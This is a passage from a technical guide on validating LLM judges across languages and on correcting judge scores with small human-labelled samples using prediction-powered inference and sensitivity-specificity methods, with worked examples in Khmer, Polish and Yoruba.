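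They report an average kappa of about 0.3, though the 50 values in their main results average only 0.21. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge overall. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones, and Aya Expanse, which was trained for multilingual work, did no better than Qwen2.5 72B. A majority vote of the three open models was more consistent than the worst of them in eight of ten comparisons, but more consistent than the best in only two.

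A low kappa can exaggerate the inconsistency here. All the answers were correct, so a good judge should approve nearly all of them, which pushes kappa down. The published figures are enough to work out how often a judge gave the same item the same verdict in two randomly chosen languages:

| Judge and task | Answers approved (%) | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, question answering | 97.7 | 0.14 | 96 |
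| GPT-4o, summarization | 65.6 | 0.54 | 79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, summarization | 59.8 | 0.23 | 63 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lowest kappa in the table but gave by far the most consistent verdicts. Llama did fail, changing its verdict on more than a third of the summaries when only the language changed.

If the translations are faithful, a judge that gives different verdicts on the same content in different languages must be wrong at least once. Consistent verdicts are much weaker evidence that the judge is right, especially in this test, which included no wrong answers.

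Parallel texts also test a judge better on facts than on fluency. A translation should keep the facts, but it may read less naturally than the original or have a tone that suits one culture and not another. If a judge gives the Khmer version a lower fluency score, the judge may be wrong or the translation may be clumsy. In the tests by Mehrabi and colleagues, average translation scores varied by 1.60 points among low-resource languages and by only 0.13 among high-resource ones. Much of that gap probably reflects real differences between the translations, because one dataset contained machine translations of varying quality. Without that dataset, language accounted for 3% of the variation in scores instead of 32.5%.

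### English, Chinese and three Finno-Ugric languages

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) included bad answers by using 419 pairs of replies in which one clearly follows the instructions better. GPT-4.1 mini translated the pairs into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and was told to preserve every mistake. Four judges, run at temperature 0, then chose the better reply in each pair. The accuracy figures below count a tie as half right.

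| Judge | English (%) | Chinese (%) | Mixed (%) | Verdicts that differ between English and Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 11.1 |

Yin didn't repeat the English test, so some of the differing verdicts may be ordinary variation between runs. The drop in accuracy is more convincing, since random variation wouldn't lower it for all four judges. The translation may have blurred some of the differences between the replies, though. A program checked the translations for missing text and changed numbers, but it wouldn't have caught the translator correcting a mistake in a reply.

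The judges did not favour English text as such. When they compared a good English reply with its Chinese translation, they called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. In the remaining cases, all four judges chose the Chinese version more often.

Chung and Freienthal, at the customer-service company Zendesk, tested a use much closer to the team's own. Six models wrote customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same specifications, and GPT-5 mini rated them. If the judge works equally well in all three languages, it should rank the six models in roughly the same order. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was at least 0.7 for grammar, readability and fluency, but for coherence it was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude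 that judging coherence doesn't carry over between languages.

The average scores in the same paper don't support that conclusion. In all three languages, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 have the two highest averages for coherence, followed by Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral. Ranking the six models by these averages gives a tau of at least 0.8 for every pair of languages. The top models are almost tied, with averages of up to 2.99 out of 3. The coherence result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

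The stable fluency rankings are encouraging, but they don't show that the scores are right, because a judge could rank the models correctly in every language and still score them all too high. The Estonian readers also agreed little with one another on fluency, with a kappa of 0.321, so their ratings are a noisy standard.

### Where the gap has narrowed

The newest judges are much more consistent across languages, at least on questions with a right answer. In the multiple-choice test, GPT-6.1 had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.95 across 23 languages, and its accuracy was lowest in Yoruba, at 93.1%. The kappa isn't directly comparable with the 2025 results, because the tasks differ and half of the proposed answers in this test were wrong. Because so many were wrong, a judge couldn't have done well by approving everything.

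Cheaper judges still have trouble, and their errors differ. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, accepted some wrong answers in low-resource languages that it had rejected in English. This happened in 8.25% of its judgments, compared with 1.03% for GPT-6.1. Qwen3.8 27B more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting answers that it had accepted in English.

Progress on judging writing quality is less clear. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, GPT-6.1's scores for the MENLO responses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the human ratings, and the other two judges did about the same. GPT-6.1's correlation was 0.13 in Polish and 0.45 in Tagalog, so the weak results weren't confined to low-resource languages. On a separate set of summaries, with roughly 100 per language, its macro-F1 was 64.9 in English, 58.0 in Swahili and 33.0 in Bengali. Noise in the human ratings may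 explain some of these differences, but a team can't predict a judge's performance from how much text a language has online.

*Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts aligned strongly with human ratings in Estonian.

### How often researchers check

Many researchers use judges in languages where nobody has tested them. Doğruöz and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology papers, as it stood in November 2025. They found 650 papers on LLM judges. Only 49 also mentioned multilingual or low-resource settings, and 33 of those actually used a model to evaluate texts. At first sight, most of the 33 papers look careful, since 23 compared the judge with human ratings or other trusted labels. The survey's notes on each paper show which languages those checks covered:

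| How the researchers checked the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Human or trusted labels in every language | 15 |
| Human or trusted labels in some languages | 3 |
| Human or trusted labels in English only | 2 |
| Human or trusted labels, languages not stated | 3 |
| Only the judge's consistency with itself | 2 |
| No check | 8 |

Mendonca and colleagues (2024), for example, built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023) translated the questions from Zheng and colleagues into Arabic and relied on GPT-4's English results as evidence that it could judge the answers. Three of the eight papers with no check used judges in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba.

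The researchers also depended heavily on a few models. Fifteen of the 33 papers used judges from a single model family, and ten of those used a GPT model as the only judge. Low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only eight papers. The search covered titles and abstracts, so it would have missed a paper on Khmer that didn't use a term such as "low-resource" there.

Doğruöz and colleagues offer a checklist for authors and reviewers. The most useful items for the chatbot team are:

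- Which languages did the judge rate, and in which of them did people check it?
- How uncertain is the result for each language?
- How well do the human raters know the language and the subject, and how did the team choose them?
- Did the team use more than one judge?
- Would a measure that doesn't use an LLM work as well, or catch different problems?

If reference texts exist, comparing their character sequences with a reply's can show that the reply is in the wrong language variety, which a judge may overlook. This makes the comparison useful even though it is a weak measure.

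### With a few native readers

For each language, the team should draw a random sample of the replies that the judge rated, because a sample picked by hand may contain too many easy or memorable cases. The readers use the same rubric as the judge, but they shouldn't see its scores or know which chatbot version wrote each reply. If possible, at least two people should rate the same replies, so that the team can compare how closely the judge agrees with the readers to how closely the readers agree with each other.

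The team also has to decide in advance what counts as agreement. Accepting any score within one point is lenient on a five-point scale, because a judge that always gives a 4 would then agree with every human score of 3, 4 or 5.

Suppose the judge and a Khmer reader give the same score to 40 of 50 replies, which is 80%. Another sample of 50 would probably give a different figure, so the team should report an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. With p as the observed share, n as the number of replies and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

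(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 50, this is (0.838 ± 0.117) / 1.077, or roughly 67% to 89%. More replies narrow the interval slowly:

| Replies | Agreements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

Fifty replies in each language are enough to identify a very bad judge, but not to show that a judge is worse in one language than in another. If the judge agrees with readers on 45 of 50 Polish replies and 40 of 50 Khmer ones, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points. The team should also report kappa and the distribution of scores alongside the percentage agreement, which can be high by chance if most replies got the same score.

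The same 50 ratings can show whether the judge's scale has shifted. The team subtracts the reader's score from the judge's for each reply and averages the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average is accurate to within about 0.28 points, which is precise enough to detect a half-point shift. The team can later use these ratings to correct the judge's averages.

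Readers also differ in how strictly they rate, so a strict Khmer reader could make a fair judge look lenient. Someone who reads both Khmer and English well could rate a few dozen replies in each language, which would show whether, by that person's standards, the judge's scale differs between the two. Without such a reader, it is much safer to compare versions of the chatbot in the same language than to compare results across languages.

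### With no readers

If nobody can read the replies, the team can damage some good text and check that the judge's score falls. It could start with 50 short passages that people wrote and published in Khmer, such as answers on a bank's help page. The judge then rates each original and each altered copy in a separate call.

| Change | Expected effect on the fluency score |
|---|---|
| Shuffle a fifth of the words | Falls |
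| Replace one sentence with Thai or Lao | Falls |
| Repeat one sentence three times | Falls |
| Swap in a fluent answer to a different question | Stays about the same |
| Change the style of the quotation marks | Stays the same |

The last two rows matter because without them, a judge that lowers its score after any change would pass. The swapped answer also tests whether the judge is rating fluency or just its overall impression of the reply.

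Hada and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4 in 2023, shuffling 10% of the words in each text. GPT-4 lowered its scores for some texts in most languages, but for one writing task it didn't change any scores in Chinese or Japanese. They suggest that GPT-4 may be less sensitive in these languages or that their word order is flexible. A simpler possibility is that neither language puts spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would have changed very little. Khmer doesn't either, so the team needs software that can find word boundaries. It should also run the test in Polish and English for comparison, though shuffling does less damage in a language with free word order, such as Polish.

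Tone is much harder to test this way. The team could translate a rude English sentence into Khmer by machine but couldn't tell whether the result was still rude.

Parallel texts can also help check whether the judge's scale is consistent across languages. The team could take professional translations of the same passages into all ten languages, damage half of them in the same ways, and compare the judge's average scores. If the intact Khmer texts score half a point above the intact Polish ones, the judge probably gives Khmer higher scores for the same quality. If the gap between intact and damaged texts is much smaller in Khmer, the judge probably works less well in Khmer.

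Translating the Khmer replies into English and judging the translations is a poor way to measure fluency, because a translator tends to smooth over clumsy phrasing. In the October 2026 tests by Mehrabi and colleagues, judges that translated a text into English first had the lowest average correlation with human scores of any prompting strategy (0.32, compared with 0.48 for the best).

These tests can only show that a judge is bad. A judge that scores shuffled Khmer as highly as normal Khmer shouldn't rate Khmer fluency. But one that catches every shuffled passage may still miss the stiff, translated-sounding phrases that the Estonian readers noticed, since planted errors are usually much cruder than a chatbot's real ones. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 lowered its scores for some shuffled Portuguese texts, but it almost always gave the top score to the unaltered texts that Portuguese speakers disagreed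 about.

The team can run the planted-error tests in the three languages for which it has readers and check whether a judge that passes also agrees with those readers. If the judge passes but disagrees with them, a pass in Khmer means very little. If it passes and agrees with them, the team has some reason for optimism about Khmer. The team should still publish the Khmer scores with a note that no Khmer reader has checked the judge, and report the share of each type of planted error that the judge caught.

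## Correcting judge scores with a small human-labelled sample

A team that has collected reader ratings to test a judge can also use them to correct its scores. The judge scores every text, readers rate a random sample, and the team subtracts the judge's average error on the sample from its average score across all texts. This removes the judge's bias from the average. The method greatly reduces the number of reader ratings needed only if the judge and the readers mostly agree on individual texts.

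### Subtracting the average error

Suppose the judge labels each text acceptable or unacceptable, and accepts 72% of 2,000 texts that no person has rated. The team draws another 200 texts at random from the same source and has both the judge and a qualified reader label them. The judge wrongly accepts 30 of these and wrongly rejects 10. Its average error is (30 − 10) / 200 = +10 percentage points, so the corrected acceptance rate is 62%.

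Statisticians call this method, which dates from 2023, prediction-powered inference. The formula is:

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ(judge − human)

Here θ̂ is the estimated share of all texts that people would accept, p̂ is the share of texts without human labels that the judge accepts, and m is the number of texts with both labels. "Judge" and "human" are 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and Σ sums the differences over the m texts.

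The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased. If the true share is θ and the judge's acceptance rate is too high by b, then p̂ is θ + b on average. In a random sample, the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels is also b on average, so subtracting it leaves θ. This works for any b, and the team doesn't need to know whether the judge is lenient on all texts or only on long ones.

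With n texts judged only by the model, and s² as the variance of the differences between judge and human, the standard error is:

√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + s²/m)

In the example, 30 of the 200 differences are +1, 10 are −1 and the rest are 0, so s² = 40/200 − 0.10² = 0.19. The standard error is √(0.2016/2,000 + 0.19/200) = 0.032, which gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 68%. The uncorrected interval, 70% to 74%, is much narrower but does not contain the corrected rate.

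The 200 human labels alone would also give 62%, with a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/200) = 0.034. Reaching 0.032 without a judge would take about 224 human labels, so the 2,000 judge calls reduce the error about as much as 24 extra labels would. At the prices in the cost estimates above, 24 quick labels cost about $12 and 2,000 calls to GPT-5.4 cost about $17, so if the team can find readers, it would do better to pay them for the extra labels.

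If a better judge wrongly accepted only 10 of the 200 texts and wrongly rejected 2, with the true rate still 62%, the standard error would be about 0.020. About 580 human labels would give the same precision.

The team can also give a weak judge less weight. The formula above equals the human acceptance rate in the sample plus the difference between p̂ and the judge's acceptance rate in the sample. If the judge accepts 75% of the sample but 72% of the other texts, the sample was probably a little too easy, and the human rate should be lowered. PPI++, a refinement of this method, multiplies that difference by a weight, λ. By the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the best weight for the first judge is 0.56, which lowers the standard error to 0.029 and makes the judge worth about 83 extra labels instead of 24.

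### Sensitivity and specificity

Rogan and Gladen proposed an older correction for medical screening in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of acceptable texts it accepts) and specificity (the share of unacceptable texts it rejects). In the example, readers accepted 124 of the 200 texts and rejected 76. The judge accepted 114 of the 124, for a sensitivity of 0.919, and rejected 46 of the 76, for a specificity of 0.605.

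The judge's acceptances include the acceptable texts it recognizes and the unacceptable ones it lets through, so p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity). Solving for θ gives:

θ̂ = (p̂ + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.72 + 0.605 − 1) / (0.919 + 0.605 − 1) = 0.62

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad texts equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every chance error. If J is 0.1, a two-point error in p̂ moves the corrected rate by 20 points and can push it below zero.

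The table shows each method's standard error for the two judges above and how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Judge with 40 errors in 200 | Judge with 12 errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.034 (200 labels) | 0.034 (200 labels) |
| Subtracting the average error | 0.032 (224) | 0.020 (583) |
| Subtraction with the best weight | 0.029 (283) | 0.019 (652) |
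| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.053 (83) | 0.023 (452) |

With the weaker judge, the older correction is less precise than ignoring the judge altogether.

Chen and colleagues found the same ordering in simulations with 2,000 texts, 20 to 200 of them labelled by humans. When the judge was right 60% of the time, intervals from the sensitivity and specificity formula were about ten times as wide as those from weighted subtraction. They also used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges to estimate how often Chatbot Arena users preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, with human votes for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with weighted subtraction and 0.76 to 0.96 with the sensitivity and specificity formula. However, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so these judges do not seem to have reduced the number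 of human votes needed.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) defend the older formula because it still works when the labelled sample has a different share of good texts from the texts being evaluated. Suppose the 200 labelled texts came from an earlier chatbot with an acceptance rate of 40%. The first judge would then wrongly accept more texts, and its average error would be +0.20. Subtracting that from 72% would give 52% for the new chatbot, although the true rate is 62%. Correcting with sensitivity and specificity would still give 62%, provided that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both chatbots.

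This method requires an accurate judge. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally good at recognizing acceptable and unacceptable texts must be right more than 85% of the time to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited judge calls. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

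Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were even smaller.

If the labelled texts are a random sample of the chatbot's current replies, weighted subtraction is the better choice. The older formula is worth considering only if the labels come from a different mix of texts, the judge is accurate, and the team has evidence that the judge's error rates on those texts also apply to the current replies.

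### A bias that hid an improvement

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free software package that applies prediction-powered inference to averages and common statistical tests. One demonstration uses an app that gives feedback after practice job interviews. A developer adds style rules to make the feedback plainer, and an LLM judge scores the old and new feedback for 60 sessions on a 25-point scale. The new version scores 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the rules appear to have had no effect.

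The judge gives longer feedback higher scores, and plainer feedback is shorter. When the developer rates 15 randomly chosen sessions in both versions and uses those ratings to correct the judge's scores, the new version leads by 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Agreement between the judge and the developer had looked excellent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83.

Arawjo simulated these scores and set the length bias to almost exactly cancel a true gain of 1.5 points, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in practice. In 60 repetitions of the simulation, the correction changed the verdict about 63% of the time.

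In a second demonstration, with real essays, the judges made the opposite error. Six inexpensive judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, scored 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Their average scores agreed well with those of trained raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66) but differed significantly between topics, with a p-value of 0.0002, the probability of differences at least this large if the topics were really equal. The raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. With 30 human-rated essays per topic, the correction raised the p-value to 0.31.

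High agreement can make false findings more likely. In Arawjo's simulations with 1–5 scores, uncorrected tests gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, probably because a steady bias stands out more when there is little random noise. The team should therefore correct the scores even when agreement is high.

### Scores from 1 to 5 and differences between systems

The subtraction works the same way for scores. Suppose the judge gives 250 Khmer replies an average of 4.2 for fluency, and on 50 other replies its scores average 0.5 points higher than a human reader's. The corrected average is 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7. If the standard deviation is 0.8 for the judge's scores and 1.0 for the differences between judge and reader, the standard error is √(0.64/250 + 1/50) = 0.15. Using only the reader's 50 scores, with a standard deviation of 1.1, would give a standard error of 0.16.

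The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reader's. With the best weight, m human labels among N texts in total are worth about:

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

In the Khmer example, ρ is 0.48, so the 50 labels are worth about 62. At the correlation of 0.30 that GPT-6.1 reached on the MENLO replies, they would be worth 54. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and advises against using a judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

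Using a single weight assumes that each step on the judge's scale corresponds to the same change in readers' ratings. The team can instead estimate a separate human average for each judge score, such as 3.9 for texts the judge scores 3 and 4.2 for texts it scores 5. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, this gave narrower intervals when the scale was uneven, but it requires enough human labels at every judge score.

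The sensitivity and specificity formula also extends to several categories, using a table of how often the judge gives each score to texts that people score 1, 2, 3 and so on. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided the ends of a six-point scale. Out of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept", but the judge gave that score to about 312. The correction reduced that count to about 265. A five-point scale requires estimating 20 separate probabilities, which is far too many for 50 labels.

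To compare two versions of a chatbot, the team should have readers rate both versions' replies to the same randomly chosen questions. The team uses these ratings to estimate the judge's error for each version, then subtracts the difference in errors from the difference in the judge's scores. If the judge scores the new version 4.2 and the old one 4.0, but overrates them by 0.5 and 0.2, the corrected difference is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the new version is slightly worse. A bias that affects both versions equally cancels out, but a preference for longer replies doesn't if the new version's replies are longer.

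Correcting scores on the assumption that the judge makes the same errors on both systems can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a sensitivity and specificity correction shared between the two models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Weighted subtraction with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

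Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear sign that the two models should not share a correction. In maths, the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction produced a significant gap of 8.9 points between models that were almost equal. Similar values of J are therefore not enough to justify sharing a correction.

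### Choosing which texts people label

Simple random selection is the safest way to choose which replies people label. Suppose the judge overrates long replies by 20 points but does not overrate short ones, and half of the replies are long. Its average error is 10 points. If volunteers choose what to rate and 90% of their choices are short, the estimated error will be only 2 points, and subtracting it from the judge's average score will leave 8 points of bias.

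The team can oversample some texts if it knows each text's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly. A text with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, and one with a one-in-two chance counts twice. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) use such weights in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* for platforms that keep changing which chatbots people compare, for example to separate close rivals. Their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in simulations. They also proved that if the judge is imperfect, the platform has to keep sampling some comparisons at random, because otherwise it would stop learning about the judge's errors on the comparisons it neglects.

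For the sensitivity and specificity formula, Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten acceptable and ten unacceptable texts first, then adding more of whichever type contributes most to the uncertainty. In the 200-text example, their rule would give about 107 acceptable and 93 unacceptable texts instead of 124 and 76. Nobody knows which type a text is until a reader has rated it, so the rule is easier to apply to texts that already have labels.

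*Metric Match* instead estimates how closely a judge's scores follow people's, using texts selected with the help of several models' scores. Such a sample isn't random, so it shouldn't be used in the simple subtraction formula.

The team should collect more human labels in languages where the judge's errors vary more. The standard error depends mainly on the standard deviation of those errors divided by √m, where m is the number of labels. If that standard deviation is 0.7 in Polish and 1.0 in Khmer, Khmer needs about twice as many labels as Polish for the same precision.

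### What else has to hold

The raters have to be competent, because the correction moves the judge's average towards theirs. If the Khmer reader is 0.3 points too generous, the corrected average will be 0.3 points too high, and the interval won't reflect that error.

The team also needs separate sets of labelled texts for tuning the prompt and for correcting the scores. If it tunes the prompt to fix the judge's mistakes on those 50 replies, the judge will look better on them than on the rest.

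The judge's errors must be the same, on average, in the labelled sample and in the texts being corrected. A new judge model or prompt requires a new correction, but the team can calculate it by running the new judge on the texts that people have already labelled. A new chatbot requires more human labelling, because readers have to rate a sample of its replies. Missing verdicts can also make the judge's average error differ between the two sets, if the judge fails to return verdicts on different kinds of text in each.

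### Why an English correction doesn't work in Yoruba

Suppose the judge's acceptance rate is 5 percentage points too low in English and 15 points too high in Yoruba. It accepts 75% of the Yoruba replies, while Yoruba readers would accept 60%. Applying the English correction to the Yoruba replies would raise the estimate to 80%, further from the readers' 60%. The LLM judges that Katzy and colleagues used to rate code comments showed much the same pattern.

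The sensitivity and specificity formula allows for a different share of good replies in Yoruba, but it assumes that the judge recognizes unnatural Yoruba as reliably as unnatural English. If the judge's specificity is 0.87 in English but 0.50 in Yoruba, and its sensitivity is 0.98 in both, it will accept about 80% of Yoruba replies when only 62% are good. Correcting with the English figures would lower the estimate only to 79%.

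Fiedler's results cover two models in one language, so they are indirect evidence, but they show how badly a borrowed correction can fail. In Zubiaga and colleagues' cross-language results, a Llama 3.1 8B judge trained on English examples had a mean squared error of 0.80 in English, 2.12 in Basque and 4.13 in Spanish, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.9, 1.5 and 2.0 points on a 1-to-5 scale. The errors were largest in Spanish, even though it has far more digital text than Basque. The 8-billion-parameter Latxa judge had the same training, but its errors varied much less between languages.

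Adjustments that don't use human labels can't make up for missing ones. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) proposes an adjustment that compares several judges' scores across languages. This may reveal that one judge scores Yoruba replies unusually high. But if every judge scores them too high, the scores alone can't distinguish that shared error from good replies.

### With only 20 to 50 labels

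A small sample can reveal a large bias, but the margins of error are wide. The table is based on an assumed acceptance rate of 62% and, for the 1–5 scores, on the Khmer figures above with 300 replies in total.

| Human labels | 95% margin for the acceptance rate, people alone | 95% margin for the corrected 1–5 average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 points | ±0.45 |
| 30 | ±17 points | ±0.37 |
| 50 | ±13 points | ±0.29 |

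LLM judges can make estimates from a small human-labelled sample somewhat more precise. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated the percentage of product search results that were relevant. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to 30 human-labelled searches reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would give without a judge. Judging 60,000 searches cost $946, but judging 3,000 for about $47 gave nearly the same precision. Beyond roughly 100 judged items per human label, more judge calls hardly helped.

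Weighted subtraction can backfire with so few labels, because the team has to estimate the weight from them as well. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that it could do worse than human labels alone. They suggest shrinking the weight by adding a constant to its denominator:

λ = covariance(human, judge) / (variance(judge) + α)

If the covariance is 0.12 and the variance is 0.20, the usual weight is 0.6, and an α of 0.10 lowers it to 0.4. This gives the judge less influence when there is little evidence for it. Arawjo's package also shrinks the weight. It does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels, and the recommended minimum is 30 for each system.

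The team can also use its Polish or English data to decide in advance how much weight to give the judge's Khmer scores, though it can't use the English data to correct those scores. The estimate stays unbiased for any weight chosen without looking at the Khmer labels, so a bad choice only makes it less precise.

If the judge matches the reader on all 30 texts in the sample, the formula gives an error of zero with no uncertainty, even though the true error rate could be almost 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary texts for each system, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one slightly too low, and disclosing this in the results.

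With 20 labels and a judge whose scores correlate poorly with the reader's, the simplest option is to report the reader's average with its interval and leave out the judge's scores. If the result has to settle a launch decision, the team needs more labels.

### When the human labels disagree

Lee and colleagues treat the human label as the truth and assume that raters agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Without that assumption, the corrected score estimates the result of having people rate every text by the same procedure.

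How the team collects and combines human labels can matter more than the correction. Suppose 60% of readers would accept each reply. If one randomly chosen reader labels each reply, the corrected acceptance rate will be about 60%. If a large panel votes on each reply and the team records the majority, the rate will be about 100%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often an individual reader accepts a reply, and the second measures how often most readers do. The team therefore has to decide beforehand whose ratings count and how to combine them.

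Random disagreement between readers doesn't bias the corrected average, but it makes the differences between judge and human scores more variable, so the team needs more labels. Consistent disagreement is harder to deal with because the formula's standard error accounts for the choice of texts but not the choice of readers. If Khmer readers' personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the average of two randomly chosen readers has a standard error of 0.4/√2 = 0.28 from the choice of readers alone. That is nearly twice the 0.15 calculated for the 50 labels, and having the same two people rate more replies won't reduce it. Adding a third and fourth reader would help more, even if each rated only a dozen replies.
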